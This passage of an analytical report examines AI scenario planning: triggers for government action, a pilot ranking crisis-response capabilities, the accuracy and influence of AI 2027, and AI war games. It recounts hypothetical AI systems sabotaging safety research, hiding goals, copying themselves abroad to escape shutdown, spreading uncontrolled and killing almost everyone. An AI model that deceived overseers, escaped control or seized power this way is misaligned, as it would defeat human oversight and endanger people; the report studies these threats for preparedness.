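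Sarma and colleagues recognise that a government that waits for mass layoffs will act too late, because better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administrative work. They therefore want the government to build these systems in advance and use the employment signpost to decide when to expand them.

The same reasoning can help planners decide where to put a trigger. METR's estimates rose from four-minute to 12-hour software tasks in just under two years, so task length doubled about every three months. Suppose a government wants a new response team ready before AI can complete a three-week project, or 120 working hours.

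If the team takes six months to set up, the length of task AI can complete will double twice in that time, so the trigger has to be 30 hours. If setup takes two years, there will be eight doublings, and the trigger has to be 28 minutes. AI passed that level long before February 2026, so the government would have to start at once. The pace could change, and these tasks are tidier than most real work, but the government can't wait for a dramatic signpost before starting slow preparations.

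A trigger also has to be visible to the people who use it. Sarma and colleagues say that AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated, but may not want to share the figure because they face competition and possible regulation. Until companies report it in a standard form, a government can't rely on it as a trigger.

Their report also cautions against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their significance once they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances. The report therefore recommends that triggers prompt a reassessment. But a reassessment is easy to postpone. A reasonable middle course would be to name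 the officials who must meet, give them a deadline and require them to publish a decision, even if it is to do nothing.

AI companies have tried stronger commitments, which require specified safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Competition also weakens the commitments. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify.

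### A pilot for choosing response capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues have made the fullest attempt so far to turn AI scenarios into a list of things a government should be able to do. In a pilot published in August 2026, they built a library of crises, rated response capabilities against each one, and ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. A government using this method would not need to know which crisis was most likely.

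The library covers four classes of threat. For each class, the team chose three yes-or-no axes, giving eight combinations, and looked for a published scenario to fit each one.

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI capability in few hands? Is the harm tangible? Has AI started to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? Does AI act without human approval? |
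| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Is the capability in few hands? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the capability in few hands? Does AI act without human approval? |

The design should therefore produce 32 scenarios, but the paper elsewhere refers to 28 and 29 without explaining the difference. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the most severe one. This makes sense for emergency planning, but the library is therefore not a fair sample of what could go wrong.

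Each response capability combines an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. The team listed 65 of them and designed a rating procedure that begins with three yes-or-no gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?

Raters then score effectiveness from 1 to 3, where 1 is no better than doing nothing and 3 changes the course of the crisis. They score side effects on a similar scale, from only financial and operational costs to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger. They write down their reasons before scoring.

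They also have to decide when in the story the government would act. It must be the earliest moment when action is needed, a well-meaning government would agree to it, and it could still reach its target. For example, an order to shut down a model may work well on the first day but be useless once the model has copied itself to computers abroad.

Five decision rules turn the ratings into rankings. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the conditions.

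| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis, no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | At least partly effective, no substitute |
| Worst-case | Load-bearing in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival |

Despite its name, the no-regret rule doesn't calculate regret, because it never compares a capability with the best alternative.

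Mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The main exception was the decisive-only rule, where cutting off or containing deployed AI led by meeting the conditions in 32 percent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met them in only 4 percent. Coordination helps in many crises, more than containment does, but it rarely ends one by itself, which containment can do.

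Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay this stable in a full study, a government could start preparing before deciding how cautious to be. That is plausible for coordination, but some of the agreement between the rankings is built into the rules. A capability that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario automatically passes the no-regret rule in that scenario, and one that passes the worst-case rule also passes the load-bearing rule. All the rankings also use the same ratings, so a mistake in the ratings would affect every ranking.

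The ratings suggest that governments can't improvise much of what they would need. Twelve of the 13 capabilities that the team rated generally required preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control, 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biology, and 36 percent for cyberattacks. Existing institutions could meet more of the need in the last two.

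In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute. The paper concludes that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". This weakens the case for a ranking, which could lead a government to buy only the top few items. If a response needs all 12, the top five could be worth very little in that crisis. The team's best answer is that coordination capabilities often appear in the scenarios with the fewest indispensable capabilities, so building them first could complete the response to at least one scenario.

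The pilot also identified four capabilities that were needed only in the very worst scenarios. All were forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. A government that wanted to guard against extinction would therefore have a short list to consider.

These results are too tentative to set a budget. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Any of the other 52 might outrank the highest-rated ones. A full study with 28 scenarios would have 1,820 capability-scenario pairs, and each person rating them all would make up to 9,100 judgments. The team tried using language models as raters, but says researchers must first check them against human experts.

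The scenarios also have no explicit weights, so the mix of scenarios in the library determines which threats count most. A different team could add a fifth class of threat, such as sudden mass unemployment, and get a different ranking. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are not strongly committed to the specific ranking. The procedure is more valuable than the results, because a critic can find the rating they disagree with, change it and see whether the ranking changes.

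### Staff, law and money

The pilot shows what a government might need but not what it already has, what each capability costs or when to pay for it. Someone has to find this out before a government can act on the ranking.

Turning scenarios into action first requires someone to be responsible for it. Britain already has a suitable process in its National Capabilities Assessment, which covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities in 2026. But Mengesha and colleagues say that no body is responsible for working out which AI capabilities are needed across departments. They propose naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking now whether officials have working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps require few resources. The team cites research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built such networks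 during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID pandemic rather than beforehand.

Containment is much harder to set up. Suppose Britain wants a desk that can order a shutdown at any hour. Staffing it takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. Six specialists at £80,000 each would cost £480,000 a year.

The law authorizing the desk would have to state who can give the order, on what evidence and for how long, and whether a hospital that loses its AI system gets compensation. Even then, a British order might not reach a model running in Virginia. Cutting off computing power is easier for the country where the computers are, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so Britain would need an agreement with the United States as well as a law.

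California has required AI developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, but a report helps only if the official who receives it can act on it.

Funding may be the hardest part. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that organisations invest too little in being able to respond because the costs fall on a few while the benefits are spread widely. A company that pays for an emergency team protects its rivals and the public as well as itself. A government department faces much the same problem if it funds a team that mostly protects other departments.

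Mengesha suggests borrowing remedies from nuclear safety, pandemic planning and critical infrastructure, including advance commitments, shared procedures and permanent coordination forums. For the shutdown desk, departments could agree now on how to divide the cost and ask the Treasury to approve two stages of funding. The first would pay for the six specialists and the drafting of the law. The Treasury would release the second, for a larger team, when a named signpost reached an agreed level, unless ministers publicly decided against it.

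## Single-path AI scenarios: accuracy and influence

Some scenario writers describe one future in detail instead of a set of alternatives, and include dates that readers can check. The two best-known AI scenarios of this kind have the same lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. He published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean.

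### How the authors built the storylines

Kokotajlo used much the same method both times. He started from the present, guessed what the next year would bring, and then treated that guess as fact while he wrote the year after. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he kept looking for the obvious next step. In 2021, models could predict text, so he expected developers to train them to generate it, which would lead to chatbots. He expected the chatbots to write notes to themselves before answering, and developers to then organise several models into teams that checked each other's work, which he called "bureaucracies".

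Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year on *AI 2027*. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

The AI 2027 team also published supporting forecasts, but the story follows from them only in part, according to Lifland, whom Filan (2026) interviewed in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team forecast computing power early and used those forecasts directly in the story. For the AI's goals, it listed several hypotheses and used the most likely one, although Lifland recalls giving it only about a 10 or 20 percent chance. The team forecast when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, only later, when moving those events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. These later forecasts therefore mostly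 explain dates the team had already chosen and are weak independent evidence for 2027.

Picking the most likely event at every step makes the story too calm. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97<sup>33</sup>, or about 63 percent. Leaving the event out will therefore probably be wrong, but a writer who includes it has to choose a month and will almost certainly choose the wrong one. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events.

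In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in early 2027, and by the end of that year AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and AI with hidden goals kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

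The team wrote the race ending first and considered it more likely. They added the other ending to show what success would involve, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but they couldn't make the geopolitics believable. That failed attempt is informative, but only to the extent that five AI forecasters can judge what governments would do.

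### How the 2021 scenario did

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), an outside reader's review, covers 35 claims about the years 2022 to 2024. Its yearly scores add up to 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were correct, compared with seven of the 16 about 2024. One would expect such a decline when each year's guesses build on the previous year's.

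Collier went through the whole scenario with Kokotajlo in 2026, and Alexander listed some of its errors in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

| Claim | Date in the scenario | What happened | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs cost over $100 million, and revenue covers the cost | 2023 | Correct | Collier |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 | Astral Codex Ten |
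| The chip shortage eases | 2024 | It got worse | Collier |
| AI beats people at Diplomacy, a negotiation game | 2025 | Late 2022 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Letting models work for longer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | Broadly correct | Collier |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet along political lines | 2024–2026 | No such split | Collier |
| AI assistants finally arrive | 2026 | Correct | Collier |

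Kokotajlo predicted AI's capabilities much more accurately than how people would use them. He accepts that his predictions about propaganda were basically wrong, and suspects that one reason was a political shift among technology companies, which he had expected to keep favouring the left. But he also says the effect could be as large as he feared without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. Without those results, that claim is hard to score.

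### How AI 2027 has done

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It estimated that progress on the measures it tracked was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication, would take about 32 months (21/0.65) and arrive in December 2027. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would last until mid-2029.

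The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent, while averaging within each topic first gives 58 to 66 percent. The authors preferred the second method because they thought computing power was less informative about AI's abilities, even though this made their scenario look less accurate. One prediction's score also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. The length of task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model, but at 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

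In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall estimate to about 75 percent. In August, their project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it between 70 and 90 percent and reported that some predictions for mid-2026 had clearly missed. The last row below comes from a review by the writer Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Claim | Date in the scenario | What happened | Scored by |
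|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Mid-2025 | 74.5 percent | AI Futures Project |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | AI Futures Project |
| Its annualised revenue is $18 billion | Late 2025 | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| It is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | Zero to two months | AI Futures Project |
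| China starts merging its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and rogue insiders | Mid-2026 | Probably not | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| Its annualised revenue is $38 billion | September 2026 | About $65 billion | Todd |

Several claims in *AI 2027* cannot be fully assessed until the end of 2026. By then, in the scenario, the stock market has risen 30 percent over the year, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington.

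These scores mostly test the easier half of the scenario. For 2025 and 2026 the authors largely extended existing trends, and they warned that their forecasts for later years were much less grounded. AI with hidden goals, the robot-run industrial boom and the deaths in 2030 all fall in those later years. Lifland himself gives less than even odds that AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

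### The authors' own revisions

Many readers took the title AI 2027 as a confident prediction that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2027. In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, while their median estimates were somewhat later. The medians were later because the range of possible dates extends much further after the most likely year than before it. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out.

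He then moved it back to 2030. But by spring 2026 he had brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it meant laying off all its human programmers.

The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4 percent. The forecasters all now expect an AI that outperforms the best human research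 teams at AI research to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 between 35 and 65 percent.

In nine months, the authors went from judging that reality was well behind the scenario to judging that it was ahead, partly because they changed how they measured progress. The February grade averaged many measures, while the November one rests on a single estimate for one company. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end the five-month lead would probably disappear.

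Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people also revised their forecasts after METR's report, although plenty of sceptics remain. The agreement among those who revised adds less support than it seems to, since they were all responding to the same evidence.

### Nearly everyone else expected less

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

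Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 percent by September.

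Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. His judgment is only partly independent because it relies on the authors' own figure of 70 to 90 percent, but he made the revenue comparison himself. AI 2027 underestimated revenue, even though its authors had set out to describe an unusually fast future. Todd also found that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

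A detailed forecast can get the pace right and still miss something that matters for policy. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, also predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, and much of the essay's geopolitical argument depended on it.

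### Who read AI 2027, and what it changed

AI 2027 got more attention than its authors expected. Lifland puts the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended it, and in May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he described how about a thousand AI agents had attacked the website Hugging Face, and warned that companies that automated their research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. His testimony shows he has access to lawmakers. The scenario's contribution to that access is less clear, because he had also forecast AI progress for OpenAI and resigned partly over its conduct.

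The AI Futures Project's shorter timelines also reached defence readers through *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article on the news site Defense One. In their RAND report on forecasting, Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for feedback, and members of his team advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios.

None of this is a law, budget or company plan adopted because of AI 2027. When Filan asked about the scenario's reception, Lifland mentioned attention, useful criticism, and people who had started working on AI safety with a clearer picture of the danger. He also believes that many readers came to take rapid progress more seriously, which is plausible, but he offered no survey to support it. The one survey the authors use to track how much the public thinks about AI had shown no increase by August 2026. They called this their biggest error, though they suspect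 they picked a poor measure. AI 2027 has clearly reached the first rung on the ladder from talk to performance, and probably the second.

### A scenario and a fall in share prices

Investors can act on a scenario much faster than governments can. On Sunday, February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a scenario in which AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers and consumer spending has collapsed. Share prices fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

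Citrini's scenario may have partly caused that week's selling, but nervous investors might have sold anyway. Fears about AI, from cheaper Chinese models to a possible bubble, had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year. A better test would check whether shares in the companies Citrini wrote about fell further than shares in similar companies it left out, and whether they did so before any other bad news arrived.

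Even a clear result wouldn't prove that investors believed the story, because a trader who thinks it is nonsense still has a reason to sell if other traders seem likely to panic. Selling shares also does nothing to prepare a country for mass unemployment.

### Can a story bring about the race it describes?

A single vivid story can distract readers from other futures, partly because its detail makes it seem more likely than it is. AI 2027 also drew attention to one year, which Lifland says readers focused on more than the team had expected. He partly blames the name.

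A story about a race might also help start one. If an American official reads that China will steal the best American model and that a lead of a few months will decide who controls the future, the official may conclude that the United States has to move faster. Chinese officials who read the same story may decide the same about China, which would give each side more reason to fear the other. Sarma and colleagues include a section on this general problem, which they call reflexivity.

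Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they aimed for accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. The race ending does not encourage racing, since both countries lose control of their AI and nearly everyone dies. In the hopeful ending, however, OpenBrain can slow down because it is a few months ahead of China, so a reader could reasonably conclude that America needs a longer lead.

Some evidence suggests that officials think this way. When Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. But he didn't attribute this worry to AI 2027, and the United States had restricted chip exports to China two and a half years before the scenario appeared. China's national push, the part of the race that would be easiest to blame on the scenario, hadn't happened by August 2026. The scenario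 could in principle be self-fulfilling, but the evidence so far is weak.

A scenario can also prevent what it describes. If the "race" ending of AI 2027 frightened governments into slowing AI down, its forecast would turn out wrong because governments had acted on it. Its authors now deal with this by forecasting what will happen if developers go as fast as the technology allows. That is sensible, but it means slow progress after a new law wouldn't count against their forecast.

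They defend the format mainly by arguing that concrete claims let others find mistakes. For example, the reader Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal pointed out problems in the model behind the dates, and the authors changed it. Lifland accepted some of titotal's specific criticisms but rejected the argument that such exercises have little value. Kokotajlo adds that writing a future out in full can reveal holes in the plot, or show that something that sounded crazy follows from a series of reasonable steps.

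### Rival scenarios

The authors also hoped critics would respond with their own scenarios, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. Some people submitted alternatives, but Lifland found them less exciting than he had hoped, especially given how many people had read the original. This slightly supports the crowding-out charge, since an open invitation and prize money didn't produce a similarly prominent rival.

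Both endings of AI 2027 leave essentially one kind of AI in charge, but some other scenarios explore alternatives. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's "What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?" The Foresight Institute's AI Pathways describes futures with less autonomous or less centralised AI.

The project's follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in 2026. While the team was writing it, Lifland described it as partly prescriptive, with the American government acting as the authors hoped, and said that writing it would force them to work out what rules an international agreement needed. A plan like this answers the complaint that AI 2027 offers only a race or a narrow escape. It also makes the authors advocates, and in November they called for an industry-wide pause, so readers have more reason to want outsiders to grade the team's forecasts.

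The clearest rival forecast comes from Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Both think even a 20 percent chance requires a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. They differ much more about 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, and his median for full automation is 2040.

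## Role-play and tabletop exercises about AI

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote AI 2027, they decided how every government, company and AI system in the story would behave. In a role-playing game, several players with conflicting goals and incomplete information make those decisions, so the story can go somewhere no single writer planned. Tabletop exercises usually leave participants less freedom, because the organisers prepare the crisis in advance. Organisers often call either kind a war game.

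### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin thought of the game Intelligence Rising after visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, where he took part in a three-person role-play about AI that ended badly. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State then developed the design. A typical game has four to 12 players and lasts about four hours, according to a description by CSER, the Cambridge centre where Avin worked.

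*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the briefing slides for players, lists four roles: the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each team tries to act as its government or company would. Within a team, one player might be the elected leader and another the leader's AI adviser.

Each round covers two years, and games often run for five to seven rounds, or 10 to 14 simulated years. In a four-hour game, players have less than 50 minutes per round. They assign their researchers to projects, negotiate with other teams and take actions such as passing a law or buying a company. They can also act in secret, with only the facilitator knowing. For example, a government could sign an agreement to slow down but continue its research in a hidden laboratory.

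AI progress in the game follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team must achieve before it can attempt others. New research makes new products possible, which bring in money or power. Games usually continue until someone develops AI that changes society irreversibly. In a debrief at the end, players can compare what they believed with what the others were doing.

In the first version, players could attempt anything and an expert facilitator decided what happened. The designers later wrote rules for each team's powers, for research and for random events. This made games more consistent and easier to run, but the facilitator still has to judge unusual actions.

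These judgments can determine the whole story. Suppose the Chinese team tries to steal Alphabet's research once in each of five rounds, and the facilitator settles each attempt by having the team roll two dice. (The numbers are invented.)

| Total needed | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 58% | 99% |
| 9 or more | 28% | 80% |
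| 11 or more | 8% | 35% |

A facilitator who thinks AI companies have poor security might ask for a 7, while one who thinks their security is good might ask for an 11. Theft would be almost certain in the first facilitator's games but happen in only about a third of the second's, even if the players behaved the same way.

### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The journal *Futures* published the study in 2025 as *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Four of its 12 recurring patterns are especially relevant to governments:

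- **Races:** teams hurry to build more powerful AI because they expect their rivals to do the same.
- **Espionage:** teams steal research from one another, so a lead can disappear if its owner neglects security.
- **Late government reaction:** governments tend to intervene only once AI is already very capable.
- **Fragile agreements:** teams do reach international agreements, but then have trouble trusting them.

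These patterns are plausible, but the game's design encourages some of them. CSER says the game lets players experience the tensions and risks of "the highly competitive environment of AI development". The teams have conflicting objectives and can cheat on agreements through secret actions, so it would be surprising if they didn't race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. That is too strong, because people who were already worried about competition designed the game around it.

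The late reaction of governments is harder to explain this way. It could be realistic, because a government that can't see what companies are doing has little reason to act early. It could also be a result of the format, because a player who has never run a government and spends the first two rounds learning the rules lets four years of game time pass.

The evidence for all 12 patterns comes from asking three facilitators for their views on the games they had run. Facilitators see the secret actions, so they know more than any player. But they remember dramatic games better than dull ones, and their own rulings helped produce the events they describe. A more reliable method would be to fill in the same form after every game, recording when players reached their first agreement and whether anyone broke it.

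The study also didn't measure whether the players changed, so it doesn't show whether playing Intelligence Rising changes a minister's views, let alone their decisions. CSER says that the organisers survey players before and after the game and that publications based on these surveys would appear "shortly", but they don't seem to have published the results. The surveys could show whether the game achieves one of its stated aims, which is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible.

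### The games behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project ran the roughly 25 exercises that informed *AI 2027*, and it has continued to run games, which can last six hours or more. Players represent the American government, China, the leading laboratories, Europe and AI safety advocates. One person plays the AI and draws its goals at random from a set that includes good, bad and mixed ones. The other players must decide how far to trust the AI without knowing its goals, much as real developers do.

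Two variants of the game show how much the outcome depends on the starting assumptions. In one, the American government was far more worried about AI and more competent than most people expect. Humans won easily because the United States led an agreement to pause. In the other, China was the unusually worried and competent country, everyone else behaved as expected, and the AI won easily. China had much less leverage over the leading companies. One game of each kind is too few to estimate how often either result would occur, but the results suggest it would be useful for Chinese and European planners to ask what they could do if the United States refused to slow down.

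AI 2027 is the clearest product of these games. The same team wrote the scenario and designed the games, so the two aren't independent evidence for the same future.

Other groups have borrowed the format. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour version with four rounds, played by 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025. The organisers first ran the AI 2027 exercise unchanged, then wrote a new scenario about animal welfare. In the game, rivalry between the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode campaigns for animals, and mass protest worked badly because governments were cracking down on unrest. Campaigners could reasonably prepare tactics that don't rely on protest, but the game doesn't show that protest would fail in a calmer world, because the organisers started it in a period of geopolitical stress.

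### RAND's "day after" exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and international partners. The format is much lighter than that of Intelligence Rising. In each simulation, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation, and respond to a crisis in two turns.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit the United States and nobody could say who was responsible. In the second, set about a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents were spreading through computer networks worldwide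 for unknown reasons.

Players wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly because what they would do if they blamed China was incompatible with what they would do if they blamed terrorists or a rogue AI. RAND had made this request likely by leaving the attacker unknown in the first turn, so the incompatibility is the more informative finding. If officials retaliated against China for an attack by a rogue AI, they could start a second crisis and lose the cooperation they needed to end the first.

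Players also wanted three things that they thought the United States lacked:

- **Fast analysis of AI systems.** They were unsure what form this should take, since most of the experts work for private companies.
- **Tougher infrastructure,** including secure communications and backup systems.
- **A response plan** for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had already spread so far. RAND chose how far the AI had spread, so their conclusion applies to that scenario rather than to rogue AI in general. A version in which officials learned of the agents on the first day would test whether early warning helps.

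Smith and colleagues don't use the four runs to choose policies, and plan to do so only after many more. RAND has already run another scenario ten times, with 119 participants, including senior officials (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). It concerned the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. If all ten groups ask for the same thing, the request probably doesn't come from just one forceful participant. But every group faced the same story, so their agreement doesn't show that the request would make sense in a different pandemic.

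### Exercises with officials and lawmakers

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two AI exercises with government and industry specialists in 2024. In January 2025 it published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on them. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information with the government about attacks on AI systems. This is a more concrete result than most AI exercises have produced, because someone who discovers an attack can look up what to report and to whom. Its weakness is that companies don't have to follow it. CISA could also have written much of it without the exercises, since it already had similar arrangements for other cyberattacks.

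In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a full-day scenario exercise in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging scenarios. This is a call for more planning, so the exercise had yet to produce a response capability, but the Privy Council Office is well placed to continue the work because it coordinates the rest of the Canadian government.

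In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives played a war game hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. As DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, they had to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Unlike most players of AI games, lawmakers can change budgets and laws. But they are less suited to testing an emergency response, because the president and federal agencies would make most of the urgent decisions in a real attack. The best sign that the game had an effect would be a later bill or budget request that addressed a specific problem the players encountered.

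### AI companies rehearse a backlash

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately gaming out what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

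The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and would move quickly to shut down AI after a disaster. They also saw obstacles to a shutdown: members of Congress might not understand the technology, a sudden slowdown could damage an economy that depends on AI investment, and nobody can take back the open-weight models people have already downloaded.

According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". The companies think regulation has no chance of passing for now, but want to influence the policies that leaders will adopt after a disaster. This is closer to lobbying than to rehearsing how to restore the water supply. OpenAI's reference to preparedness exercises suggests that the companies may also be practising technical responses in private. But outsiders can't learn from exercises whose results stay secret, and the public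 has a strong interest in knowing whether a company has practised shutting down its own models.

In *The Day After 2*, the communication scholar Sean Lawson (2026) argues that the companies are reusing a script from 30 years of cybersecurity policy. In this script, a disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the disaster, or fear of it, will make the US government act. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it.

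RAND turned "the day after" into a planning method in the early 1990s, and its current AI exercises draw on that method. Lawson traces the name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. In a well-known 1996 study, RAND imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks against its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that when the United States did go to war with Iran, cyberattacks were the least effective of Iran's responses.

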